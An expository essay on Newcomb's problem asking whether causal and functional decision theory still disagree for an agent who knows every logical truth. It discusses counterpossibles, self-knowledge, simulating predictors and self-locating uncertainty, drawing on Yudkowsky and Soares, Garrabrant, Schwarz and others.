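# Do Causal and Functional Decision Theory Still Disagree About Newcomb's Problem When the Agent Knows Every Logical Truth?

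## Newcomb's problem, the rival theories and logical omniscience

Newcomb's problem, formulated by the physicist William Newcomb, is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when she is unsure what her choice will bring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it in 1969 as a case in which two standard principles of choice conflict. Philosophers still disagree about the answer. Causal decision theory (CDT), which evaluates acts by what they bring about, recommends taking two boxes. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed as a rival in *Functional Decision Theory*, recommends taking one. The two theories may disagree because they describe different agents, one a perfect logician and the other a limited reasoner. Judging that explanation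 requires a precise statement of both theories' rules and of what a perfect logician would know.

### The problem

An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before she arrived, a predictor forecast her choice, putting the million in box B if it predicted one-boxing and leaving the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Its forecasts have been right 99% of the time. Nothing will now change the contents of either box, and the agent knows all of this.

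| | Forecast of one-boxing (box B full) | Forecast of two-boxing (box B empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

To simplify the calculations, Yudkowsky and Soares measure utility, or how much the agent wants an outcome, in dollars, so her second half-million matters exactly as much as her first. They also assume that the predictor is 99% accurate for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

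Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in every column of the table, so decision theorists say that it *dominates* one-boxing. But nearly everyone who one-boxes leaves with $1,000,000 and nearly everyone who two-boxes leaves with $1,000, so an agent who uses these results to calculate the expected payoff of each act will take one box.

### Three decision rules

CDT and FDT share most of their method with a third theory, evidential decision theory (EDT). Under all three, an agent maximises expected utility. For each available act, she lists the possible outcomes, multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability supposing she performs the act, and adds the products. She then picks the act with the largest total.

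The theories disagree about what it means to suppose that an agent performs an act. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who keeps a model of the world and edits a copy of it once for each act. She uses the edited copy only for calculation and need not believe it. Each theory has a different rule for making the edit.

Under EDT the edit is ordinary conditioning. The agent treats the act as a piece of news, as if she had just learned that she was going to perform it, and revises her other probabilities to fit:

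> EDT(P, x) = the act *a* that maximises E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what she has observed, V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is the average value of V given what follows the bar. In Newcomb's problem she observes nothing that bears on the choice, so x drops out. Given that she one-boxes, box B is 99% likely to be full, and her expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, it is 1% likely to be full, and her expected utility is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the one-boxing figure at one point, but their own probabilities give $990,000.) The calculation works only if she has not already ruled out either act, because conditioning on an act with probability zero means dividing by zero.

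Causal decision theorists object to treating an act as news. Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads. That is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss does nothing to bring the second about, and anyone who wanted a second head would gain nothing by arranging the first. CDT therefore needs a model with more in it than probabilities. It adds a graph, G, whose arrows run from causes to effects, and it replaces conditioning with *intervention*, an operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised and wrote as "do":

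> CDT(P, G, x) = the act *a* that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

Intervening on a variable means setting its value directly and recomputing only what lies downstream of it. In Newcomb's problem, the graph starts from the agent's predisposition, the settled facts about her that incline her toward one act or the other. Arrows run from the predisposition to her act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of box B. The act and the contents of the box determine the outcome, which determines V.

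The operation do(ACT = one-box) sets the act to one-boxing. We then follow the arrows forward and recompute the outcome, then V. No arrow leads from the act back to the predisposition, so the predisposition stays the same, and so do the prediction and the box. Conditioning on one-boxing would have changed the probabilities of all three, because one-boxing is evidence about the agent's predisposition.

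Intervening on the act does not change *p*, the probability that box B is full, so *p* has the same value in both expected-value calculations. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which simplifies to *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*. An agent with *p* at 0.99 compares $990,000 with $991,000, and one with *p* at 0.01 compares $10,000 with $11,000, so both take two boxes. A competent predictor can follow this reasoning too, so an agent who follows CDT will usually find box B empty and leave with $1,000.

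The argument does not depend on Pearl's graphs. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested weighting each outcome by the probability of a conditional of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. Lewis later gave a version without such conditionals. His agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend causally on her act, then uses those probabilities to average each act's value across the hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem the hypotheses are "the box is full whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the various versions give equivalent recommendations when their background assumptions are met, and in Newcomb's problem they all favour two-boxing.

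FDT keeps the operation of intervention and applies it somewhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function, which takes her beliefs and goals as input and returns an act. What her body does depends on the function's output. So does a good forecast of what her body will do, because a predictor with an accurate model of her is in effect working out the same function. The FDT agent's graph therefore has a node for the output of the function, with one arrow to her act and another to the prediction, and she intervenes on that node:

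> FDT(P, G, x) = the act *a* that maximises E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

The name in quotation marks refers to a variable in the agent's model that stands for whatever her function returns on these inputs. (Yudkowsky and Soares underline the inputs instead of using quotation marks.) The formula refers to itself, but this is harmless because she can have a variable for the output without yet knowing its value, just as a schoolchild can write *s* for a sum before doing the addition.

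If she sets her function's output to one-boxing, she takes one box and, along the other arrow, box B becomes 99% likely to be full, so her expected utility is $990,000. If she sets it to two-boxing, the box is only 1% likely to be full, and her expected utility is $11,000. She therefore takes one box. She calculates the same expected utilities as an EDT agent, but by intervening on her function rather than conditioning on her act.

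The formulas also handle observations differently. A CDT agent conditions her probabilities on what she sees. An FDT agent treats the observation as one of the function's inputs, so it determines which variable she intervenes on. This difference doesn't matter when box B is opaque. All three rules recommend the same act in simple settings, where anything that correlates with the agent's act does so because the act causes it.

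### Subjunctive dependence and counterpossibles

FDT adds an arrow from the function to the prediction, which Yudkowsky and Soares explain with a pair of calculators. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048, someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, although neither machine has sent the other a signal. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. A fault, such as a cosmic ray striking a circuit, could make the displays differ, so the inference from one to the other is not quite certain. The inference from the agent's act to a 99% accurate prediction is uncertain in the same way.

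Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that "causal" is the right word for the connection between the two calculators. Any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of history, which might be a common cause of the match, but Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the displays to agree even if the calculators were on different sides of the universe and their makers had discovered arithmetic independently. They also distinguish subjunctive dependence from mere correlation. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. They count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down the Paris calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different.

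Pearl gave an account of how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Nobody has yet given a comparable account for subjunctive dependence in general, so FDT's formula takes the graph G as given. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

An FDT agent must also suppose impossible things. An example is the sentence "if 6288 + 1048 were 7337, both calculators would show 7337". The sum is necessarily 7336, so the "if" clause is impossible. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles*, defines a counterpossible as a counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause, and an FDT agent cannot avoid them. Her function, like addition, has one output for a given input, so if that output is in fact one-boxing, the function could not have returned two-boxing. Standard theories of counterfactuals make every counterpossible trivially true, so FDT needs another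 account of them, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant that they do not have a satisfactory one.

### Logical omniscience

An agent is *logically omniscient* if she is certain of every logical and mathematical truth. That includes the output of any fully specified program, since the code and the input determine the output. No human comes close to this, but standard probability theory assumes it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains why. Suppose exactly one of a list of possibilities is actual, and each is assigned a number that is zero or more, so that the numbers sum to 1. The probability of a proposition is the sum of the numbers assigned to the possibilities in which it is true. A logical truth is true in all of them, so its probability is 1, and a logical falsehood is true in none, so its probability is 0. The same holds for arithmetical truths and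 falsehoods, provided arithmetic is the same in every possibility on the list. Anyone whose degrees of belief fully obey the probability axioms is therefore logically omniscient.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, show how demanding logical omniscience is. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, in the logician's sense that the first claim cannot be true while the second is false. By the laws of probability, a proposition is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a reasoner who obeys those laws must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, she must be certain that it is not. Either way, she cannot give the claim a probability of 10%, which is roughly what a sensible person who couldn't compute the digit would give it,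 since there are ten digits and no reason to favour the 7.

A traditional argument for the axioms of probability sets the same strict standard by ruling out any beliefs that expose their holder to a sure loss in betting. Suppose a limited reasoner will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can always profit from her. If it is a 7, he buys the ticket and gains 90 cents, and if it is not, he sells her one and keeps the 10 cents. He needs no inside information about the world, because the deal loses her money in every possibility. Garrabrant and colleagues note that only a logically omniscient reasoner could meet the traditional standard, and they propose a weaker one. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as share prices that shift as she thinks, and require only that no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit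 them indefinitely.

A logically omniscient reasoner can work out the digit by calculation, but she can't work out how a coin landed if someone has tossed and covered it. A world where it landed heads and a world where it landed tails are both logically consistent, so she gives each 50%, like anyone else, and has to look at the coin to learn more. Doubt about the coin is *empirical uncertainty*, while doubt about the digit is *logical uncertainty*, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, define as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs.

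A reasoner can have empirical uncertainty without logical uncertainty, or the reverse. Demski and Garrabrant imagine Alexei, a video-game player who can hold every possible game in his mind at once. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any deterministic game he knows exactly which button presses produce which pictures on the screen, so all his uncertainty is empirical. They also describe an agent who is certain which mathematical description fits her universe but cannot work out most of what follows from it. An agent like Alexei, facing Newcomb's two boxes, would know what every program outputs on every input but might still not know which program she herself is running, or whether this is the one time in a hundred that the predictor has made a mistake.

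## The claim that the two theories describe different agents

Nobody who faces Newcomb's boxes will know the output of every program. That gap between the ideal reasoner and the real one suggests a peaceful end to the dispute between CDT and FDT, in which each theory turns out to be right about an agent of its own. Set out as an argument, this different-agents explanation runs as follows:

1. CDT is a theory of ideal agents, who know every logical truth.
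2. FDT is a theory of agents inside the world, who cannot compute everything that follows from what they know.
3. Each theory advises its own kind of agent correctly.
4. So the dispute ends once both sides settle on one kind of agent.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from counterpossibles. An FDT agent has to suppose that her decision function returns an output that it may not in fact return. For a reasoner with limited computing power, this is no stranger than supposing that some distant digit of pi is a 7, which might be true for all she knows. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this uncertainty when they defend the practice by pointing out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. A logically omniscient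 agent already knows whether every conjecture is true and what every function returns, so it is natural to suspect that FDT offers her no guidance and that only CDT is left.

### Ideal agents and agents inside the world

The premises also echo a contrast that Demski and Garrabrant draw between two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, and all his uncertainty is empirical. He can treat himself as an indivisible atom, press a button and see what happens. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a full model of it, and it may contain copies of her or other reasoners who are modelling her. CDT's intervention looks a lot like Alexei's button, since it sets the act from outside and traces the effects forward. FDT seems suited to Emmy, since it draws an arrow from the agent's function to someone else's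 prediction.

But Alexei and Emmy differ both in how much they can work out and in whether they are part of the world they reason about. Newcomb's problem depends on the second difference, because a predictor with a good model of the agent can base its forecast on that model however much mathematics the agent knows. Demski and Garrabrant's formal version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent acting in an unknown environment. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, but no program could generate AIXI itself, so none of those environments contains an exact copy of it. If Emmy learned every logical truth, she would still share a world with her copies and predictors. A logically omniscient agent facing Newcomb's problem knows as much logic as Alexei but, like Emmy, is part of the world she reasons about.

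Demski and Garrabrant say that an agent who modelled her own world in every detail would also need a complete model of herself, which could not fit inside her own head. But they think a model can be useful even if nobody could build it. They imagine a programmer complaining that a theorist's model would never run on a real computer, and the theorist replying that she only wants to understand something that also matters for programs that do run. They add that an idealisation can end up too unlike the thing it was meant to explain. For Newcomb's problem, the idealisation has to preserve the predictor's connection with the agent, and making her logically omniscient need not remove that connection.

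Neither theory's formula restricts it to one kind of agent. CDT recommends two-boxing because it pays $1,000 more whether box B is full or empty, and following that reasoning takes only subtraction. CDT therefore tells even a person who can't compute a digit of pi to take both boxes. FDT tells the same person to take only box B, so the theories still disagree about a single, limited agent. Anyone who maintains that they describe different agents would have to say that CDT's advice is wrong for limited agents. That would make two-boxing a mistake for every human being, and causal decision theorists would have conceded the original argument.

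Yudkowsky and Soares, however, present FDT as a normative principle for action and a direct rival to CDT. They allow the agent's model of the world to be anything from a collection of intuitions to a full Bayesian probability distribution, which is what a logically omniscient agent has. In their account, the theories differ only in the model the agent uses and the edits it makes to that model, not in the agent's computing power.

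An earlier paper from the same research programme conflicts even more directly with the premise that CDT advises ideal agents correctly. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) look for a procedure that takes a description of a world and of an agent in it, and identifies the best act available to her. They say outright that nobody could run such a procedure, but they want it because someone who cannot define the best decision in theory is probably not ready to design shortcuts for finding it in practice. They reject CDT even as an ideal. They imagine a CDT agent who knows everything about the world and evaluates every possible act, and they grant that she is impractical, but argue that any real system that approximated her would be approximating the wrong thing. They may be mistaken, but their objection is to CDT's advice to an ideal agent, so the first three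 premises cannot all describe what they believe.

### Garrabrant's three axes

The published remarks that come nearest to the different-agents explanation are in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation that Rob Bensinger posted online in 2021. It brought Demski and Garrabrant, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), together with Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith had been thinking of FDT roughly as an updateless version of CDT. Garrabrant replied that he sees decision theories as positions in a cube, with three choices to make:

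| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent takes herself to be | A physical object | An algorithm |
| How she supposes that she takes an option | By counterfactuals, as in CDT | By conditioning, as in EDT |
| What information she uses to evaluate it | Everything she has observed (updateful) | A prior, set before the observations (updateless) |

According to Garrabrant, FDT is mainly about whether to regard the agent as a physical object or as an algorithm. He thinks most decision theorists have never really considered the idea that "I am an algorithm". In Demski's slightly different account, an agent cannot swap her whole algorithm for another, but she can think as if she controls every instance of it and not just the one in her own body. She can go further and evaluate *policies*, which are complete plans that assign an act to each thing she might observe.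 Demski's example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the predictor looks at what the agent would do on seeing a full box. Someone who thinks in terms of instances but not policies might handle the ordinary problem well but be baffled by this one.

A card game from Demski and Garrabrant shows what it means to be updateless. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability, *p*, that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob minimizes his own losses by reporting his true belief, and he is good at reasoning about Alice. An updateful Alice shows a low card, because *p* is then 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob can work out that she would do this, so when she hides a high card he knows it is high, *p* is 1, and she loses a dollar. Her average loss is 50 cents. An updateless Alice never shows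 her card, so *p* stays at ½ and she loses 25 cents every time. An updateful Alice would still lose 25 cents more per game, on average, if she and Bob were logically omniscient, so the difference doesn't depend on logical uncertainty.

Garrabrant then offered a view he said he partially holds, that "updateless-algorithm EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner". On this view, real reasoners are not ideal, and all three choices give them tools for getting approximately the right answer. He added that naively pretending to be an ideal reasoner leads to catastrophe.

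The ideal reasoner in Garrabrant's view still identifies with her algorithm, even though the view resembles the different-agents explanation in recommending one thing for her and warning the rest of us against copying it. In Newcomb's problem she evaluates the policy of taking one box, finds that box B is very probably full given that policy, and takes one box. Standard CDT treats her as a physical object choosing a single act, and recommends taking two. An ideal agent therefore gets conflicting advice, but the different-agents explanation requires the conflict to disappear when both sides are discussing her.

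The claim also gets the pairing of theories and agents backwards. Garrabrant described EDT as obviously correct in the way that Bayesian probability is, and CDT as "an uglier thing that gets the same answer in ideal conditions". He thinks CDT's structure helps an agent whose beliefs are odd or incomplete, as the beliefs of agents inside the world always are. So he would pair CDT with the limited agent. He suggests that ideal conditions remove a disagreement between CDT and EDT, but he makes no such claim about algorithms and physical objects.

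The claim comes from a chat message that gives no argument, and its author only partly holds the view, so it is not strong evidence about which theory is right. Demski did not accept the claim as it stood. He called it "Scott's Paradox", after Garrabrant's first name, and expects it to dissolve as researchers find better concepts, because he thinks a true ideal of rationality should also give sound advice to agents inside the world.

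Another remark in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* supports the explanation better. Bensinger reported Soares's recollection of why Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, does not endorse the way Yudkowsky and Soares handle counterpossibles. As Soares remembered it, Dai hoped to get counterpossibles from ordinary conditioning on a logically uncertain probability distribution. An agent would suppose that her function returns "one box" just as she might suppose that a digit of pi is a 7, by conditioning on something she has not ruled out. This approach requires logical uncertainty. An agent who knows her own function and has no logical uncertainty gives every output except the actual one probability zero, so she cannot condition on the others. She would then have no way to compare her options, so she would not end up agreeing with CDT.

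### Two rival explanations

People who suspect that CDT and FDT are at cross purposes may instead mean that the theories answer different questions. On this reading, CDT is about which act is best for an agent now standing in front of the boxes, and FDT is about what sort of chooser it would be best for her to be, or to have committed herself to being. The same agent, with the same knowledge, can ask both questions.

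There is much to be said for this claim. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a CDT agent would eagerly sign a binding contract to take one box if she were offered it before the predictor made its forecast, because signing causes the million to appear. CDT and FDT agree about the contract, and disagree only when there was no contract and the forecast has already been made. A causal decision theorist could say that FDT is a good theory of what to commit to, and that keeping such a commitment is irrational even though it was rational to arrange. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time in this way. They themselves would reserve the word "rational" for ways of deciding that the best theory of action endorses, so part of the disagreement may be about that word. *You're Not One "You"*, a blog post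 about decision theorists talking past each other, gives a similar account in which the different agents are one person at different times.

The two approaches can also disagree about commitments. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who has obtained an artificial agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is confident of payment. After he gets the code, but before he decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay. He allows for this in his forecast. A CDT agent declines the rewrite. It reasons that nothing it does now affects how the old code behaves in the blackmailer's analysis, and that if the virus is coming anyway, it would rather be able to pay. If it is certain that the analysed version would also decline, it will give up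 as much as $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory on which the agent accepts, because the analysed version would reason in the same way and the blackmailer, foreseeing this, would not release the virus. Both answers are about what sort of agent to become, so the distinction between acts and commitments cannot explain the whole dispute.

The two camps may instead disagree about what is doing the deciding. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. If the word "box" appears twice on a page, there are two tokens of one type. A CDT agent intervenes on a token, the particular act her body performs, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on the type and so changes every token of it, including the one in the predictor's model. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the FDT agent in effect has a twin inside the predictor's mind. Each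 side will find the other's view of that twin absurd, because someone who thinks of herself as the function counts the twin's output as her own doing and someone who thinks of herself as a single body does not.

If this is the real disagreement, comparing the two agents' winnings will not settle it, because each side calculates an agent's prospects from its own view of what she controls. Yudkowsky and Soares try to avoid the metaphysics. They say that their talk of a function that both systems implement is only meant to keep the exposition simple, and that they take no position on what kind of thing a computation is. They may be able to stay neutral on that question, but their rule still needs an account of what changes along with the agent's output, and a causal decision theorist can reject that account without denying any theorem.

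If either rival explanation is correct, knowing more logic would not resolve the disagreement. An agent cannot learn from any theorem whether to ask which act is best or which commitment would have been best, or whether she is a body or a function that several bodies compute. CDT and FDT should therefore go on disagreeing about agents who know every logical truth, unless the different-agents explanation is the correct one.

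### Removing logical uncertainty

That difference provides a test. We can hold the decision problem, the utilities and the beliefs about contingent facts fixed, make the agent certain of every logical truth, and see whether the two theories recommend different acts. If they do, logical uncertainty is not what divides the theories. That result would not show whether the camps have different questions or different deciders in mind, since we would expect it in either case.

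When the agent knows which theory she follows, a comparison of CDT and FDT cannot hold all her beliefs fixed, because one version of her believes that she runs CDT and the other believes that she runs FDT. A predictor may also treat the two versions differently. Their other beliefs about how the world works can still match, and the predictor can fill the boxes by the same rules for both.

The harder problem is that "logically omniscient" describes more than one kind of agent, because an agent who knows every program's output may or may not know which program is her own. Similarly, a traveller who has memorised the railway timetable cannot say where she will be at noon if she does not know which train she is on.

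A *self-ignorant omniscient agent* is in the traveller's position. She does not know which program she runs, or does not know its inputs. If she thinks it 60% likely that her program one-boxes and 40% likely that it two-boxes, those are her probabilities for her own act. All her doubt is empirical, and as far as she knows, she might do either.

A *self-knowing omniscient agent* also knows her program and its inputs, so she can derive what she will choose before she chooses. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian agent who knows her own source code should know her own action. They add that giving up logical omniscience does not remove the difficulty, because a limited agent may also be able to predict herself.

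An omniscient agent may also know the predictor's program and the information that went into it. She can then derive the forecast and so the contents of box B. Demski, in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, thinks that what EDT recommends in Newcomb's problem can depend on whether the predictor or the agent knows her act better. We can compare the omniscient agent with someone of ordinary logical ability who knows the contents from looking inside the box. If CDT and FDT each give the same advice to both agents, that advice depends on knowing what is in the box, and omniscience matters only as a way of finding out.

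If CDT and FDT disagree about one of these agents, that would count against the different-agents explanation. Agreement would count for it if the theories disagree about an otherwise similar agent who is uncertain about logic. One of the theories may also give no verdict, as can happen with EDT, because an agent cannot condition on an act that she has ruled out. Yudkowsky and Soares write EDT's rule so that it ignores such acts, which leaves a self-knowing agent only one option to consider. CDT can still set her act by intervention, whatever she expects to do. FDT has to specify what would follow if her function returned something that she knows it does not return. The example of a mathematician working on an unsolved conjecture does not show how to do this, because this agent has no unsolved conjectures.

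If FDT made no recommendation for an agent who knows every logical truth, that would support the premise that FDT is a theory for limited agents. The dispute would remain, because CDT and FDT would still recommend different actions for limited agents.

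## A predictor that simulates the agent

Suppose the predictor forecasts the agent's choice by simulating her. It scans her before she sees the boxes, copies the program she runs, and runs the copy on an exact description of the choice ahead. It puts the million in box B if the copy takes only box B, and leaves box B empty if the copy takes both boxes. Assume for now that the copy is perfect and the program is deterministic, so the forecast always matches her act.

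A self-ignorant omniscient agent has narrowed her own program down to two candidates, Solo and Duo. In this problem, Solo takes only box B and Duo takes both boxes. She thinks it is 60% likely that she runs Solo and 40% likely that she runs Duo, and she can't calculate which. She can consider what each theory recommends without being sure that she will do it.

Under CDT, the agent holds fixed which program the predictor copied, so box B is 60% likely to be full whichever act she considers. One-boxing is worth 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $600,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.6 × $1,001,000 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $601,000, so CDT recommends two-boxing. Under FDT, she supposes that her function returns a given act, and the copy returns the same act because it computes the same function. She gets $1,000,000 if the function returns one-boxing and $1,000 if it returns two-boxing, so FDT recommends one-boxing. The theories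 therefore disagree even though the agent has no logical uncertainty.

FDT's figures are open to an objection. If the agent runs Duo, she knows that "Duo returns one-boxing" is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 = 7337. Someone could give her a graph that shows what to write down for the case where Duo returns one-boxing, but it is hard to say what would make the graph correct.

### A supposition that could be true

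Wolfgang Schwarz explained why he thinks this problem is serious in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a blog post based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Mathematicians who assume for the sake of argument that there is a largest prime accept whatever follows, even a contradiction. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, then supposing that Duo one-boxes implies that box B is both full and empty.

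Schwarz also doubts that an agent's probabilities remain coherent under such a supposition. While supposing that Duo one-boxes, the agent presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that Duo does not one-box. Her probabilities under the supposition then violate the rule that a proposition is at least as probable as anything that implies it. A logically omniscient agent sees this inconsistency at once, although a reasoner with limited computing power might never notice it.

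Schwarz asks why the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. She could instead suppose, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A." This supposition is contingent, since some possible agents do choose A. It is also a *centred* proposition, one about who or where the thinker is and not just about what the world contains. He adds that some of the agents who choose A may not follow FDT, but he doesn't see why that should matter. In his reading, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an FDT agent is certain she follows FDT, and they hold this certainty fixed under every supposition without saying why.

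His proposal suits the agent who is unsure whether she runs Solo or Duo. "I am the kind of agent who takes one box" is true if she runs Solo and false if she runs Duo. Supposing it true means supposing that she ran Solo when the predictor scanned her. Under that supposition, the predictor copied Solo, the copy took one box, and box B holds the million. If she supposes instead that she is the kind of agent who takes both, she supposes that the predictor copied Duo and that she gets $1,000. She varies only which program she runs, which is an empirical question, so she never has to imagine a program returning something other than its real output.

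The agent therefore does not need logical uncertainty to one-box. If anything, logical omniscience helps her, because if she could not work out what Solo and Duo do, she would not know which program went with which supposition. She can make the supposition by conditioning on having a certain program or by intervening on which program she has. Both methods give the same figures here, but the figures can differ when something like a lesion influences which program she has.

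CDT still recommends taking both boxes, because nothing the agent does now can affect which program she was running at the time of the scan. Schwarz himself would two-box, and he calls one-boxing "insane" in a version of the problem where both boxes are transparent. He defends this view with a blackmail case, in which the victim can escape ruin by paying $1, once, to a blackmailer who is very good at predicting who will pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz answers that this victim is already being blackmailed, so she can't choose to avoid it. Similarly, the agent in front of the boxes can't choose to have been running Solo at the time of the scan.

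Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT also requires impossible suppositions, since the agent must imagine her act changing while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this. He says that when a causal decision theorist considers taking one box, she considers a scenario in which her decision function outputs one-boxing. He adds that the versions of CDT due to David Lewis, James Joyce and Brian Skyrms never require her to suppose anything impossible.

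A simulating predictor makes his answer somewhat harder to defend. If she runs Duo, the copy has already taken both boxes, and to evaluate one-boxing under CDT, she must suppose that she takes one. This is still logically possible, because her brain could depart from its program after the scan, like a calculator struck by a cosmic ray. The two recommendations differ because CDT places the imagined change after the scan, while the contingent supposition places it before. Both suppositions describe possible worlds, and someone who knows every theorem can consider either.

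Ordinary language doesn't settle how much of the past we should change when we suppose that the agent acts differently. Suppose box B is empty. Schwarz thinks it is natural to say that if she took only that box, she would get an empty box. He grants, following Terry Horgan, that a highly reliable predictor makes a "backtracking" reading available, on which a different act would have meant a different past and so a full box. Perfect simulation supports this reading about as well as any case could. But people may be able to read a sentence this way without having any reason to base their choices on that reading.

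### A variant that ranges over decision functions

Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject a similar way of avoiding counterpossibles, which they call FDT′ (FDT-prime). An FDT agent asks what would happen if her decision function had a different output, whereas an FDT-prime agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. She goes through a list of functions, works out how well she would do if she implemented each one, and imitates the best. Her actual function, *d*, carries out this search and is not on the list.

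In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled *d*, the function the agent implements. If she imagines only that she herself implements some other function, *f*, the prediction stays the same and no longer matches her act. To restore the match, she has to imagine a world where everyone who predicts *d* predicts as if *d* behaved like *f*. Since *d* does not behave like *f*, she needs an account of what would follow if it did, which means she must again evaluate a counterpossible.

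This argument works against an agent who imagines changing functions after the predictor has studied her, but not against one who imagines having had the other function all along. Suppose she runs Duo and imagines having run Solo instead. The predictor copies whatever program it finds, so it would have copied Solo, which would have taken one box. She does not have to imagine Duo taking one box. The forecast still matches the act, because the scan would have worked equally well on Solo. For a predictor that scans and simulates, then, FDT-prime's difficulty does not carry over to Schwarz's supposition.

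The argument is stronger when the copy did not come from the agent. Imagine that an engineer on the other side of the universe happened to write Duo independently, and that his machine's output decides what goes into box B. If our agent had been running Solo, his machine would still have been running Duo. She could keep the match by conditioning if she already knew that the two programs were identical but not which program they were. Intervening on her own program would break the match. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares want an FDT agent's supposition to cover that distant machine, as in their example of the calculators. To keep the match while intervening, she has to suppose that Duo itself behaves differently. The contingent supposition can therefore replace FDT's when the predictor scans the agent, but not in every case.

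Schwarz objects to FDT's wider reach. In a case he calls Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT tells him to have children. If he intervened only on what kind of agent he is, his father's choice would stay fixed and he could remain childless and content. So in some cases where the two suppositions give different advice, a critic of FDT would prefer the narrower one.

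### The agent may be the simulation

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, suggests that predicting someone's choice in Newcomb's problem is "you-complete", meaning that a reliable predictor would need a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of the person. The agent could then not simply assume, as she has so far, that she is the person in front of the real boxes and not the copy inside the predictor's computer. If she is the copy, her choice affects the forecast in an ordinary causal way.

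Logical omniscience doesn't help the agent work out whether she is the person or the simulation. Both run the same program on the same inputs, so they can prove the same theorems, and no theorem identifies which of them is proving it. Philosophers call her doubt *self-locating* uncertainty. She could know every physical fact about the predictor's laboratory, including that it contains one person and one simulation, and still not know which one she is.

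CDT can work with this kind of doubt. Let *q* be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that what she cares about, whichever she is, is how much money the real person takes home. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill box B. That is worth $1,000,000 to the real person, whatever the real person then does. If she is the real person, the box already has its contents and one-boxing costs her $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing when

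> *q* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *q*) × $1,000

which simplifies to *q* > 1/1001. She needs to be only about 0.1% confident that she is the simulation. At even odds the case is overwhelming. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, put the advantage of one-boxing at $499,500 when *q* is one half. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* makes the same point about a version with see-through boxes, where the thousandfold difference in payoff outweighs even a small probability of being simulated. It puts the actual probability at two-thirds if the predictor runs two simulations.

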